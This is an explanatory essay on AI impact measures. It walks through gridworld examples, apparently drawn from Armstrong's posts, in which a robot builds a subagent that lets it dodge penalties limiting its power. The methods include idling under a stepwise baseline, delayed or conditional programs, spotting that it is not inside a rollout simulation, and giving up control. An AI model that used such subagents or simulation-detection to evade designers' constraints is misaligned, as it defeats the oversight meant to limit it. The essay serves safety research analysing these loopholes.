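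Turner also asked how the robot could earn its reward when the subagent, not the robot, was on the blue button. He assumed that the reward counted any robot on the button, and Armstrong confirmed this. Armstrong added that if the reward required the original robot to be there, the subagent could cripple that robot and carry it to the button. Requiring the agent's own presence therefore does not by itself stop it from acting through a subagent.

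*Grounding Human Machine Interdependence Through Dependence and Trust Networks* (Falcone and Castelfranchi, 2022), a paper on cooperation between agents, similarly separates an agent's personal powers from its social powers, which it draws from other agents. In its terms, agent *i* depends on agent *j* for a task if *i* lacks the power to do it and *j* has that power, whether or not either of them knows this. But the paper adds that an agent does not really have a power unless it knows it does.

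That last condition matters for agents that learn by trial and error. If the robot has never discovered that carts obey requests, it will estimate its attainable utility at 0.349 even when an obedient cart is beside it. This estimate will be too low until the robot happens to ask. A penalty based on what the agent has learned can therefore miss an ability that a penalty based on a complete model would count.

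Designers can also limit the agent's access to resources without listing everything it might do. *Overlaying Governance* (2026), which proposes an authorization framework for AI agents, describes constraining an agent's full action space as difficult and constraining its access to resources as more tractable. In the grid, the designers could lock away the loose parts without foreseeing every machine the robot might make from them, but the robot could still ask an existing machine for help.

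### Policies with and without memory

A Markovian policy chooses an action from the current state alone, or from the current state and the number of steps taken so far. A non-Markovian policy can also use earlier events. In symbols, if *s*ₜ is the state at step *t* and *a*ₜ the action, then

- a fixed Markovian policy has *a*ₜ = *π*(*s*ₜ);
- a Markovian policy that varies with time has *a*ₜ = *π*ₜ(*s*ₜ);
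- a policy that depends on the history of states has *a*ₜ = *π*(*s*₁, *s*₂, …, *s*ₜ).

Suppose a lamp is either green or red, and a machine can either walk or wait. "Walk on green, wait on red" is a fixed Markovian policy. "Wait at the first step, then walk on green" varies with time. "Walk at the third step only if the lamp was green at the first" depends on history, because the machine must remember a colour it can no longer see.

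The number of policies grows quickly as the agent can use more of the past. The table shows how many there are for three steps, excluding those that choose at random.

| What the policy can use | Situations to decide in advance | Number of policies |
|---|---|---|
| The current colour | 2 | 2² = 4 |
| The current colour and the step | 2 + 2 + 2 = 6 | 2⁶ = 64 |
| Every colour so far | 2 + 4 + 8 = 14 | 2¹⁴ = 16,384 |

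At the third step there are eight possible histories, because the lamp has shown one of two colours three times. A history-dependent policy needs a decision for each of them, as well as for the two histories at the first step and the four at the second, which makes fourteen decisions in total. A robot with a keypad that has one key for "walk" and one for "wait" could therefore use fourteen key presses to program any of the 16,384 policies into a subagent, although its nominal action set would contain just two relevant actions.

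An agent acting alone gains nothing from the extra policies in a standard Markov decision process whose state it can fully observe. Suppose the agent can reach the same state at the same step through two different histories, and its policy acts differently after each. The state and the agent's next actions determine the probability of every future reward, regardless of the earlier history. One of the two continuations is therefore at least as good as the other, and the agent can use it after both histories without losing anything. Repeating this argument from the last step back to the first shows that the best of the 64 time-varying policies is at least as good as any of the 16,384.

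The step number can still matter when time is short. An agent with three steps left may do best to set out for a distant reward, but with one step left it should take whatever is within reach. If the problem continues forever with discounting, the agent doesn't need even the step number, and one of the four fixed policies does at least as well as any other policy. This is why designers usually search only among Markovian policies when they compute attainable utility.

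### A subagent that responds to the agent

The argument depends on the rest of the world reacting only to the current state and the agent's action. A subagent can violate that condition if it remembers the agent's earlier actions and the model's description of the state omits that memory.

Let *π*_A be the agent's policy and *σ*(*π*_A) the policy that the subagent follows in response. The rule *σ* gives the subagent's behaviour for every way the agent might behave, including ways in which it never will. The agent's attainable utility for an auxiliary reward *R* is then

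*V*_R(*s*) = max over *π*_A of E[ *R*(*s*₀) + *γR*(*s*₁) + *γ*²*R*(*s*₂) + … ], when the agent follows *π*_A and the subagent follows *σ*(*π*_A).

If *σ* always gives the same policy, the subagent behaves like a conveyor belt, which runs the same way whatever the agent intends. If *σ* gives different policies, the subagent's policy depends on the one the agent chooses, so what the agent could have achieved depends on how the subagent would have reacted.

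Suppose the robot programs the cart to wait for two turns after a request before setting off. Once the cart is finished, the robot needs one turn to ask, two turns of waiting and two turns of travel, so its attainable utility for the red button is 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.590, the same as before it began to build. This assumes that there are no parts left for another cart and that the robot cannot change the program. But the delay applies only to requests. The cart can pursue the robot's real task at full speed, and if the robot never makes a request, nobody will see the cart wait.

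*Appendix* gives an example of such a promise in a world where robots can learn to teleport. The subagent commits to getting the robot to the red button two turns after the robot asks. The robot never asks, but the commitment still affects the penalty because the robot could ask.

Armstrong described the measure as an instruction not to let the expected value of *R* change, on the assumption that the agent will maximise *R*. A subagent can act one way if that assumption is true and another way if it is false. One commenter suggested that the problem arises because the agent imagines itself with different goals but treats the subagent's behaviour as known, so it can choose a subagent that responds to those imagined goals in a convenient way. Armstrong agreed that this was part of the explanation.

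In practice a subagent rarely knows the agent's policy directly. It sees the agent's moves and receives its requests, and has to infer the rest, which is why memory is so useful to it. A subagent with a copy of the agent's program could work out its response in advance.

The response rule may also change. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) points out that an AI agent keeps learning after someone else gives it authority. If the cart learns, it may stop waiting for two turns, or stop obeying. The robot's attainable utility would then change even though the robot had done nothing. This problem doesn't arise in Armstrong's examples because the robot can rely completely on the program it writes.

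### Counting memory as part of the state

Whether a policy is Markovian depends on what the model includes in the state. Suppose the state includes only the positions of the robot and the cart. One turn after the robot makes a request, both are in the same positions as before, so the model treats the situations before and after the request as the same state. But the robot's attainable utility is 0.590 if it has not asked and 0.9⁴ ≈ 0.656 if it asked last turn, so no single value is correct for that state.

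We can fix this by adding the cart's memory, *m*, to the state. While the cart stands still, *m* needs three values: no request, two turns to wait, and one turn to wait. A request changes *m* from "no request" to "two turns to wait", and *m* then counts down by one each turn until the cart sets off. The cart now needs only the pair (*s*, *m*) to decide what to do, so its policy is Markovian.

The same step works for any policy with a memory. If the rule for updating the memory uses only the current state, the agent's action and the old memory, then the enlarged state contains everything needed to predict the next one. In the lamp example, treating each of the fourteen histories as a separate state gives 2¹⁴ fixed Markovian policies on the enlarged set of states, the same 16,384 as before.

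A designer can describe the subagent's promise within an ordinary Markov decision process, where the standard methods for computing attainable utility work. This weakens the objection that Armstrong's example relies on an exotic kind of policy. The result still includes the promise, because the robot could ask and the cart would respond. Adding the memory therefore makes the calculation correct, but it doesn't prevent the robot from choosing a promise that suits it.

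Including memory in the state also makes the calculation larger, since ten bits of memory multiply the number of states by up to 1,024. If the cart keeps a log that nobody can erase, each new entry makes every state with the old log unreachable. Because relative reachability averages over every state, it would count these losses in the same way as broken vases unless the designer gave them less weight.

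### Four indirect routes

An agent can act indirectly by asking an existing system to act, building a new one, persuading a person or starting a physical process. How much control the agent keeps afterwards varies between these methods, and indexical measures are sensitive to that control.

| Route | Whether the other party can refuse | What the agent can still change afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Asking an existing system | Only if its rules or judgement allow it | As much as the system will accept new requests |
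| Building a new system | Only if the builder allows it or makes a mistake | Anything from everything to nothing, depending on the program |
| Persuading a person | Yes, and the person may later have second thoughts | Only what further persuasion can achieve |
| Setting a physical process going | No | Whatever the agent can still catch, block or divert |

An existing system can give an agent an ability before the agent does anything. Suppose an obedient cart is already in the room when the robot is ten steps from the red button. The robot's attainable utility is 0.729 from the outset and stays there as the robot walks to three steps away, because asking the cart is at least as quick as walking. Without the cart, the same walk would have raised the value from 0.349 to 0.729. The measure therefore does not detect the robot's approach when the cart is present. If someone then switches the cart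 off, the robot is already three steps from the button.

The request itself does have a measurable impact. After the robot asks, the cart is two turns from the button, so the attainable utility rises from 0.729 to 0.81. The deviation from doing nothing is 0.081, the same as for a step from three squares away to two.

Several helpers can make the effective action space harder to restrict. Falcone and Castelfranchi distinguish OR-dependence, in which an agent needs any one of several others, from AND-dependence, in which it needs all of them. With two obedient carts in the room, disabling one leaves the robot's attainable utility unchanged. If the red button worked only when both carts pressed it together, disabling either one would remove the indirect route.

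When the agent builds the system, its control depends on the program it writes. The cart with the two-turn delay gives the robot less control than an obedient cart but more than a cart that ignores requests. The robot may also restrict itself by building a machine it cannot later command. Armstrong concentrates his criticism on building because, of the four routes, it gives the agent the most freedom to choose *σ*.

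Persuasion gives the agent less reliable control. Suppose the auxiliary reward counts people as well as machines, and a person could reach the red button two turns after a request but refuses half the time. A refusal is final and takes one turn, and the robot then has to walk ten steps. Its attainable utility is 0.5 × 0.9³ + 0.5 × 0.9¹¹ ≈ 0.521, compared with 0.729 for an obedient cart. If the robot became more persuasive, this value would rise towards 0.729, even though nothing in the room had moved. To measure this increase, a designer needs a model of what the person believes and how the robot could change those beliefs.

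A physical process, such as a boulder rolling down a slope or a moving pattern in SafeLife, cannot respond to a request. Here *σ* is constant, and the agent keeps control only if it can intervene physically. The lack of control is not a measure of how much damage the process will do. A boulder could crush an object that the robot was never able to use. A measure that compared states of the world could count that loss, but a measure of the robot's own abilities would value it at zero.

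### Weak, mild and strict delegation

Research on multi-agent systems had already classified indirect action by the relationship between the parties. Castelfranchi and Falcone presented their theory in *Towards a theory of delegation for agent-based systems* (1998). *Delegation and mental states*, a 2006 talk by Troquard, Castelfranchi and colleagues, lists that theory's three kinds of delegation as weak, mild and strict. Strict delegation, the strong form, rests on an explicit agreement.

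In 1999, Falcone and Castelfranchi's *Levels of Delegation and Levels of Help for Agents with Adjustable Autonomy* defined the two ends of this range. In weak delegation, agent A expects agent B to do something useful anyway and includes that action in its own plan, without asking or influencing B. In strict delegation, A asks, B accepts the task, and each knows what the other has agreed to. In mild delegation, which falls between the two, A influences B without an agreement.

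These kinds of delegation are a separate classification from the four routes. A robot delegates weakly if it waits for a passing cart to clear its path. The delegation is mild if the robot leaves a crate where the cart will push it to the right place, and strict if the robot asks the cart to move the crate and the cart accepts. Falcone and Castelfranchi also allow the most basic level of delegation to something without a mind, so in their account a robot that places an object on a conveyor belt is delegating to the belt.

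Longin and Nguyen, in *Delegation as a communicative act*, use "delegation" more narrowly. They hold that the delegator must both rely on someone and intend to communicate that reliance. They distinguish delegation that the other party may refuse, as when a car owner asks a mechanic for a repair, from an order, as when a company's president sends an employee to a press meeting. In both cases the delegator needs the authority to change what the other party may or must do. For example, the mechanic was not allowed to repair the car until the owner asked.

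The broader definition is more useful for impact measurement, since an agent can cause harm through a belt or an unsuspecting person without communicating anything. But Longin and Nguyen show that permission enlarges what the delegate may do, while the delegator's own abilities may stay the same, so an indexical measure can easily miss the effect. Castelfranchi, in *Grounding Organizations in the Minds of the Agents*, likewise separates basic delegation from institutional delegation, in which the delegator also hands over resources and responsibility.

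Even an agreed task can leave the delegate considerable freedom. Falcone and Castelfranchi call delegation closed when the delegator specifies the task completely and open when the delegator leaves some of it to the delegate, for example by naming only the result. They argue that open delegation is often necessary because the delegator lacks the local knowledge to fill in the details. The two can then carry out a plan that neither knows in full. The delegate may also do more than the delegator asked, or reach the same result by another method. Falcone and Castelfranchi accept that a more intelligent and autonomous delegate is less likely to do exactly what the delegator expects.

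This makes an open request hard to include in a calculation of attainable utility. The designer has to predict how B will use its discretion, which A itself may be unable to do. A's control also depends on who checks the result. Falcone and Castelfranchi list four possibilities: A, B, a third agent, or nobody. If nobody checks, A may never learn that it needs to send a correction.

*Delegation and mental states* (Lorini, Troquard and colleagues, 2007), a paper with the same title as the talk, translates part of the theory into logic and reduces it to passive and active delegation. In both, agent *i* wants agent *j* to bring about a result and does not believe that the result is already true. Delegation is passive if *i* thinks *j* may do this whatever *i* does now. It is active if *i* believes *j* will not do it unless *i* intervenes, and does not believe the result will come about regardless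 of what *j* does. In the talk's example, Gabriela either expects her flatmate to clean the bathroom or forces her to.

Lorini and colleagues prove that in active delegation agent *i* intends agent *j* to bring about the result, while in passive delegation *i* has no such intention. Their test resembles the comparison with the no-op, since both depend on whether the result would happen without the agent's intervention. But the logic uses the agent's beliefs, while an impact measure uses a prediction of what would actually happen.

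Delegation to the same subagent can change from active to passive. While the robot is assembling the cart, the cart's errand depends on the robot, so the delegation is active. Once the cart is running on its own, it will finish the errand whether the robot moves or stands still. The delegation is then passive, and comparing the robot's action with doing nothing for one more turn shows no difference in what the cart will do.

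## Penalties that look one step back, and how a subagent empties them

Any comparison that goes back only one turn does not catch a subagent that is already running. Armstrong first worked this out in *Appendix*, where the danger is a robot that gains the ability to teleport.

### The robot that must not teleport

The robot stands in a very long corridor and earns a reward of 1 for pressing a blue button at the far end. Every three squares along the top of the corridor is an alcove, one or two squares deep, with a glowing square at the back. A robot that steps on a glowing square can teleport anywhere from then on, which represents becoming very powerful.

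To discourage the robot from gaining the power to teleport, the designers use a red button that does nothing and that the robot can reach only by teleporting. An auxiliary reward gives Ω if the robot is ever on this button. If the nearest glowing square is *k* moves away, the robot needs *k* moves and one jump, so its attainable utility is Ω*γ*^(*k*+1). With *γ* = 0.9, Ω = 100 and a starting *k* of 2, this is 72.9. A step towards the glowing square raises it to 81, and a step away lowers it to 65.61. At *λ* = 1, the penalties for these steps are 8.1 and 7.29, both far more than the blue button is worth. The robot therefore zigzags down the corridor, always two moves from the nearest glowing square, and presses the blue button without having gained the power to teleport.

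Suppose the parts for a second robot lie within reach. *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* gives a useful program for it: do nothing for the first two turns, then do whatever the builder wants. In the corridor, waiting three turns is safer because the robot itself needs three turns to reach the red button. The table assumes that building also takes three turns.

| Turn | Robot | Subagent | Attainable utility | The same, had the robot done nothing that turn | Deviation |
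|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Assembles the body, without legs | Cannot move | 72.9 | 72.9 | 0 |
| 2 | Enters the program | Cannot move | 72.9 | 72.9 | 0 |
| 3 | Fits the legs and switches it on | Starts its wait | 72.9 | 72.9 | 0 |
| 4–6 | Does nothing | Waits | Any value | The same value | 0 |
| 7–8 | Does nothing | Walks to a glowing square | Any value | The same value | 0 |
| 9 | Does nothing | Teleports to the blue button | Any value | The same value | 0 |

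During the first three turns, the robot's quickest way to the red button is still two steps and a jump. The subagent can neither shorten nor block that trip, because it stands still until the trip would be over. From the fourth turn, the robot's attainable utility no longer matters, because the robot is doing exactly what the baseline assumes.

The blue button's discounted reward is 0.9⁹ ≈ 0.39 by this route. It would be about 0.005 if the agent walked down the corridor instead and the walk took fifty turns. In *Appendix* the subagent sets off at once, so building the subagent is worthwhile if the walk takes more than three turns longer than building it. The wait raises that margin to six turns.

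Armstrong suggests that the robot could bounce back and forth if the designers prevented it from standing still. If the penalty counts only gains in ability, the subagent can also take the robot apart, with the robot's help, so that the robot can't gain any abilities.

### Why standing still costs nothing

To prove this, let *s* be the previous state, *a* the agent's last action and *T* the transition rule, and assume for now that *T* is deterministic. The stepwise inaction baseline compares *T*(*s*, *a*) with *T*(*s*, ∅), where ∅ means doing nothing.

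1. If *a* = ∅, then *T*(*s*, *a*) = *T*(*s*, ∅).
2. The deviation between a state and itself is zero, so the penalty is zero.

An agent that does nothing on every turn after building a subagent therefore never incurs another penalty, whatever the subagent does.

Those lines don't depend on what the deviation measures. Krakovna had told Armstrong that the trouble came from the baseline as well as the measure, and he agreed in another post, *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures*. The "twenty billion questions" measure, for example, tracks facts such as the night-time brightness at the South Pole. If a subagent covers the Pole with floodlights while its builder does nothing, the floodlights are on in the stepwise baseline too, so every reading matches. The subagent's only constraint is that its builder must always be able to do nothing.

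Randomness in the environment complicates the proof slightly. If designers compare the actual state with a separately simulated one, the two can differ by chance, and Armstrong notes that the penalty then mixes the agent's impact with that randomness. The attainable-utility formula avoids this because it compares averages. For an idle agent, the penalty is |*Q*(*s*, ∅) − *Q*(*s*, ∅)|, which is zero even in a random environment.

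Designers want this property because it discourages interference. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) adopts the stepwise baseline partly because it never penalizes an agent for not acting. But this is safe only if nothing the agent started is still running when it stops acting.

The same problem arises without any subagent. An agent that leaves the front door open on its way to the shops has no incentive to close it. *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures* (Krakovna, posting as Vika, 2020) gives the example of an agent that has set a car moving and has no incentive to brake for a pedestrian at a red light.

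The penalty can discourage the robot from stopping a subagent. Suppose the auxiliary reward is given when any robot is on the red button, and the subagent is one turn away from it. If the robot does nothing, its attainable utility will be 100 on the next turn. If it permanently cuts the subagent's power, only the robot's own three-turn route remains, worth 72.9. A measure that counts losses would therefore assign a deviation of 27.1 to stopping the subagent and none to letting it continue.

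### What rollouts catch

In a comment on *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures*, a reader objected that the problem was really about delayed effects. The commenter was probably Krakovna, who had used the same winding-road example elsewhere. Without inaction rollouts, the stepwise baseline misses such effects even when there is no subagent, so the commenter thought only the version with rollouts was worth considering.

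Rollouts do make a difference. Suppose again that the auxiliary reward counts any robot, and that the robot builds a subagent to press the red button. The subagent waits one turn, walks for two and then teleports, so it arrives in four turns, while the robot could get there in three. The robot's attainable utility when it switches on the subagent is therefore still 72.9, since waiting for the slower machine would be worth only 65.61. A reader of *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* described this loophole, in which an agent builds a machine slightly worse than itself at the auxiliary goal and sets it loose.

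A penalty without rollouts is zero here, even though a robot is about to press the one button that the designers were watching. A rollout produces these figures:

| Turns of doing nothing after the switch-on | Attainable utility with the subagent | Attainable utility without it | Deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 72.9 | 72.9 | 0 |
| 1 | 72.9 | 72.9 | 0 |
| 2 | 81 | 72.9 | 8.1 |
| 3 | 90 | 72.9 | 17.1 |
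| 4 | 100 | 72.9 | 27.1 |

The robot now incurs a penalty on the turn when it switches the subagent on.

In Armstrong's original example, though, the rollout still shows no deviation. The commenter explained that the auxiliary reward, as they read it, is given only when the original robot reaches the red button, and that the subagent goes to the blue button instead. If the reward counted any robot and the subagent did go to the red button, the original robot would incur a penalty for creating the subagent.

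This narrows Armstrong's claim. He had shown that a subagent makes every measure with a plain stepwise baseline ineffective, but with inaction rollouts the agent can avoid the penalty only through subagents that leave its attainable utilities unchanged, such as the teleporting subagent. Being able to reach the red button was a good indicator of teleportation, because only a teleporting robot can reach it, but the button is a poor indicator of what a robot will actually do, since a robot can teleport without ever pressing it.

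### Choosing rewards that a subagent will trigger

The commenter proposed choosing auxiliary rewards so that any active subagent obtains at least one of them and an idle agent obtains none. One candidate is a reward for being in any state except the one before the subagent existed.

Suppose this reward is 1 for every turn spent outside the starting state, and nothing in the room moves by itself. If the robot has changed nothing, it can leave the starting state on the next turn, so its attainable utility is 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 9. In any other state it is 10. The rollout without a subagent stays at 9, while the rollout with one reaches 10 as soon as the subagent has changed anything, and this difference produces a penalty.

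Armstrong, in his comments on *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures*, answered that this requires a general way of identifying subagents, which he thought might be impossible. The commenter replied that it requires only a way of identifying the starting state. The commenter is right about this, because the calculation doesn't depend on identifying a subagent and would give the same result for a rolling boulder.

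But the reward barely reflects how much has changed. The deviation is 1 whether the subagent moves a pebble or takes over the building, and it is also 1 when the robot takes its own first step down the corridor. The reward fails altogether in a room where things move by themselves, because both rollouts soon leave the starting state. The commenter offered it only to show that creating a subagent can incur a penalty, and it does show that. Designers would still need rewards that distinguish a dangerous subagent from a harmless errand. A reward for any robot on a glowing square would work in the corridor, but designers would have to think of the glowing squares in advance.

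A very large set of auxiliary rewards might cover dangers that nobody had foreseen. Armstrong thought a rich enough set would behave much like "twenty billion questions" and probably leave the agent unable to do anything. Turner disagreed in a comment on *Appendix* and suggested a counterexample, the set of all linear functions of the pixels in the agent's camera (weighted sums of their brightness). Neither tested this on an agent that could build a subagent.

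### From the stepwise baseline to the inaction baseline

Armstrong's main answer to the commenter was that rollouts change which baseline the agent effectively faces. Suppose the robot switches the subagent on at turn *t* and then does nothing for ever. The penalty at turn *t* compares two futures:

- subagent on, then ∅, ∅, ∅, …
- subagent never switched on, then ∅, ∅, ∅, …

The robot really will do nothing, so the simulation with the subagent on matches what will happen. The other simulation is the world in which the robot did nothing from turn *t* onwards. The difference between the two simulations is what an inaction baseline starting at turn *t* would measure. Every later penalty is zero, so the robot incurs the whole penalty when it switches the subagent on.

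One reader objected that the two baselines differ, since a stepwise comparison always branches off at the agent's last action. Armstrong agreed that they differ in general but pointed out that they coincide for an agent that acts once and then idles. The reader accepted this.

The agent has therefore exchanged one set of restrictions for another. In the teleporter example, neither the robot nor the subagent is allowed to press the red button. The robot is also barred from gaining the power to teleport, but the subagent is not.

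Whether a subagent can evade the penalty also depends on how far ahead the designers simulate. Naiff and Goel note that the window must be long enough to include an action's delayed effects. If it covers twenty turns, a subagent programmed to wait twenty-one does nothing in the simulation. A discounted average over all future turns is harder to evade by waiting. A fifty-turn wait would shrink the penalty to about 0.005 of its size, but it would shrink the task reward just as much if both had the same discount factor. Naiff and Goel also consider judging a plan of several steps as a whole, so that building the subagent and then standing idle would count as one plan. Effects that arrive after the plan ends would still escape the penalty.

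### Rollouts under another policy

Designers who consider inaction unsafe might simulate a safer policy, such as keeping a car on the road. If they keep ∅ for the baseline and use another policy, *π*₀, for the rollouts, they open a new loophole. Armstrong's subagent then has this program:

- While the robot follows *π*₀, keep its attainable utility where it would have been without a subagent.
- If the robot ever departs from *π*₀, do anything at all.

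In every simulation the robot follows *π*₀, so the subagent behaves and the deviation is zero. But the real robot stands still, so as soon as *π*₀ would have moved it, the subagent can tell that it isn't in one of the designers' simulations, and nothing restrains it any longer.

This doesn't work if the rollouts use inaction, because the robot then behaves identically in the simulation and in reality. A separate signal doesn't help either. In an early version of Armstrong's argument, the robot released the subagent by spinning on the spot. A reader pointed out that the spin would incur a penalty, because the subagent goes everywhere if the robot spins and then waits, whereas nothing happens if it only waits, and Armstrong corrected the post.

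He advises using the same policy for the baseline and the rollouts. Lindner and colleagues suggested, for another reason, simulating the agent's actual policy, which also closes this loophole. An agent that plans to idle after building its subagent would also idle in the simulation. According to Armstrong, this again amounts to an inaction baseline that starts when the subagent is created.

### The price of building a subagent

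An agent may still create a subagent even if doing so incurs a penalty. Armstrong argued that the penalty has to be larger than the penalties for the agent's other options. Standing idle forever has the lowest penalty, but designers want a useful agent, so they adjust the penalty weight or the task reward until it does something. Creating a subagent with fine control over the auxiliary rewards might then be the useful option with the lowest penalty. The commenter agreed that the penalty for creating a subagent should be compared with the penalties for the other options.

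The commenter's winding road example shows how the penalty can favour building a subagent even if the agent would have steered just as well. Suppose that at each of twenty bends, doing nothing leads to a crash, and avoiding the crash counts as a deviation of 1. An agent that steers the car itself accumulates a penalty of 20. If it instead builds an automatic driver before the first bend, it incurs a penalty of 1 for the difference between arriving and crashing, and then does nothing. The commenter regarded this as a general fault of inaction rollouts that needed fixing.

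The penalty an agent incurs for building a subagent depends on the order of the work. In the table for the corridor, the robot enters the program before it fits the legs. Armstrong recommends programming the subagent as early as possible and making the program hard to change. Suppose the subagent could carry the robot to a glowing square in one turn instead of two. If the robot could still rewrite the program once the legs were on, it could have the subagent carry it there, and its attainable utility would rise from 72.9 to 81. A fixed program that doesn't allow the subagent to do this prevents the rise.

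Building the subagent may also use up resources. If the work drained the robot's battery so much that the robot needed an extra turn to reach the glowing square, its attainable utility would fall to 65.61. The subagent's program would have to make up the difference, for example by having the subagent push the robot if it ever headed for the red button.

Flo, who summarised *Appendix* for the Alignment Newsletter, thought that building a subagent could also reduce what the agent itself can do. If specialised subagents are easy to build, much of an agent's ability may lie in the machines it could still make. Suppose another auxiliary reward concerns a lever twenty steps away, and the robot could use the same parts to build a cart that gets it there in five turns. Its attainable utility for the lever is 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.590. Once it has used the parts on a machine that goes to the blue button, it has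 to walk to the lever, and the value falls to 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.122. A measure that counts losses would assign a deviation of 0.469 to the decision to build that machine.

Armstrong replied that the agent only needs to be clever enough to find a subagent whose construction has no measurable impact. The subagent's program could include a promise to reach the lever within the five turns if the robot ever pursued that reward. Such a promise is easy to write for a single auxiliary reward, but Armstrong acknowledges that the number of constraints grows with more rewards, because the subagent must be able to keep every promise. He expects a capable agent to cope, because it has far more actions available than a robot on a grid and only needs a smaller penalty than its alternatives would incur. His constructions prove that such subagents are possible on grids he designed, but for richer worlds he relies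 on the agent's ingenuity. Flo's objection is strongest where parts are scarce and a general-purpose subagent takes much longer to build than a specialised one.

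## Penalties that compare the world with one where the agent never acted

An agent can reduce a stepwise penalty to zero by building a subagent and then standing still. The inaction baseline prevents this because it compares the actual world with one in which the agent has done nothing since the start. That world contains no subagent, so anything the subagent does can count as a difference. Armstrong showed that a subagent still usually helps the agent get round the penalty if the deviation measure counts gained abilities, but not if it counts lost ones. Krakovna had expected both attainable utility and relative reachability to hold up under this baseline.

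### Excess power and joint power

Suppose the designers track one auxiliary reward, *R*. Let *b* be the baseline state and *V*_R(*b*) the agent's attainable utility there. Let *v*_R(*s*; *π*_A, *π*_S) be the discounted reward that the two machines can expect from the actual state *s* if the agent follows *π*_A and the subagent follows *π*_S. The response rule *σ* gives the subagent's policy for each policy the agent might choose. Armstrong defines the agent's excess power as

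*P*_A = max over *π*_A of *v*_R(*s*; *π*_A, *σ*(*π*_A)) − *V*_R(*b*).

This is the agent's best result, given how the subagent would respond, minus its best result in the baseline. It is positive if the agent has gained ability and negative if it has lost some. The joint power of the pair is

*P*_A,SA = max over *π*_A and *π*_S of *v*_R(*s*; *π*_A, *π*_S) − *V*_R(*b*),

which is how far above the baseline the two could push the reward if both tried.

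Joint power is never smaller than the agent's excess power (*P*_A,SA ≥ *P*_A). Its maximum is taken over every combination of policies considered for excess power, plus the combinations that *σ* rules out, and adding options cannot lower a maximum.

To penalize power over several auxiliary rewards, the designers apply a function *f* to the power for each reward, multiply each result by a nonnegative weight, and add them up. Call the sum *D*_A for the agent alone and *D*_A,SA for the agent and subagent together. The designers would like to limit *D*_A,SA, but they can only write down *D*_A because they have no general way of identifying a subagent. The proof shows when limiting one also limits the other.

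### Losses and gains

Gains are positive here, which reverses the sign convention in Krakovna's general form. A measure that counts only losses therefore uses *f*(*x*) = max(−*x*, 0), and one that counts only gains uses *f*(*x*) = max(*x*, 0).

For losses, the argument takes three steps.

1. Since *P*_A,SA ≥ *P*_A, it follows that −*P*_A,SA ≤ −*P*_A.
2. Replacing negative numbers with zero preserves the order, so max(−*P*_A,SA, 0) ≤ max(−*P*_A, 0).
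3. Adding up over all the auxiliary rewards gives *D*_A,SA ≤ *D*_A.

If the agent keeps its own penalty below 0.1, the pair's penalty is also below 0.1, so the designers have limited the pair without mentioning the subagent.

For gains, the function increases with *x*, so the same inequality gives *D*_A,SA ≥ *D*_A. The agent's penalty may be zero even when the penalty for the agent and subagent together is as large as the subagent's abilities allow.

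A weaker limit survives. Let *π* be the policy that the agent really follows. Its result can't exceed the maximum over all the agent's policies, so

*v*_R(*s*; *π*, *σ*(*π*)) − *V*_R(*b*) ≤ *P*_A.

Let *d*_A be the gains penalty computed from the left-hand side. Then *d*_A ≤ *D*_A, so a limit on the agent's penalty also limits how much of the auxiliary reward the two machines actually collect, but not how much they could collect if they tried.

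Attainable utility preservation counts both increases and decreases, since |*x*| = max(*x*, 0) + max(−*x*, 0). Under the inaction baseline, it therefore still stops the pair from losing abilities and from actually exceeding the baseline, but not from becoming able to exceed it.

The proof does not depend on a grid or on the number of auxiliary rewards. It uses only the maximum in the definition of ability and whether *f* increases or decreases.

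### The red button in numbers

In the grid with the red and blue buttons, the robot starts eight squares from the red one. If it does nothing, nothing changes, so with *γ* = 0.9 the baseline attainable utility is always 0.9⁸ ≈ 0.430. The table gives the penalty on gains at *λ* = 1.

| Position | Robot's attainable utility | The pair's best result | Robot's penalty | The pair's penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
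| Robot at its starting square, no subagent | 0.430 | – | 0 | – |
| Robot one step from the red button, no subagent | 0.9 | – | 0.470 | – |
| Obedient subagent one step from the button, robot at its start | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.470 | 0.470 |
| Independent subagent one step from the button, robot at its start | 0.430 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.470 |

The penalty fails in the last row because it counts only the robot's options. The subagent could press the red button on the next turn, but the robot could not make it do so.

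Without a subagent, the robot must choose between a slow route and a penalty. The long corridor takes 28 turns, so the blue button is worth 0.9²⁸ ≈ 0.052 by that route. If the robot took the short corridor, it would have incurred discounted deviations of about 0.99 by the time it stood beside the red button, more than twice what the blue button is worth at that distance. A subagent can reach the blue button in nine turns without any penalty. According to *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated*, building the subagent is worthwhile if it takes less than nineteen turns. If it takes three, the reward is worth 0.9¹² ≈ 0.282, over five times as much as the robot could get by taking the long corridor.

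In this grid, a one-way door next to the blue button keeps the long corridor free of penalty, because a robot approaching from that side cannot go back through the door towards the red button. If the designers remove the door, the end of the long corridor is also within eight squares of the red button. The robot then incurs a penalty on either route, and building a subagent becomes the only way to get the blue button pressed without a penalty.

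### Control

The obedient and independent subagents in the table differ only in whether the robot can redirect them. If a subagent carries out every order at once, the robot in effect chooses *π*_S as well as *π*_A. The two maxima are then the same, and *P*_A = *P*_A,SA. An obedient subagent would have to take the long corridor for the same reason as the robot.

The robot can therefore evade a limit on gains only by giving up control of the machine it has built. Naiff and Goel add that the agent could also persuade a human to do what it wants. That person, too, would have to take no further instructions from the agent.

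### What the subagent still cannot do

An independent subagent is still partly constrained, because the limit on actual outcomes remains. Suppose the red button lies in the short corridor, where any machine taking that route has to step on it, and the auxiliary reward counts any robot on the button. Once the subagent sets off, the robot can get the button pressed by waiting, and its attainable utility rises from 0.9⁷ to 1 as the subagent approaches. Before discounting, the penalties add up to about 2.25. The robot would do better to send the subagent by the long corridor. In the version without the door, the robot can't take that corridor itself without a penalty.

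A small change to the auxiliary reward shows how narrow this restriction is. Suppose the reward is given only if a robot stays on the red button for an odd number of turns. The subagent can then walk straight over the button, pausing there for one extra turn. It collects no auxiliary reward because it spent two turns on the button. If the robot took the same walk, its penalty would rise as it approached the button, however long it planned to stay. This is because its attainable utility is calculated by assuming that it would do whatever earns the most auxiliary reward, which here means leaving after one turn.

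Armstrong says the change replaces a rule about power with a rule about results. The robot must not increase its ability to change the auxiliary reward, but the subagent only has to leave that reward unchanged. In a comment on *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures*, he says attainable utility roughly becomes "twenty billion questions".

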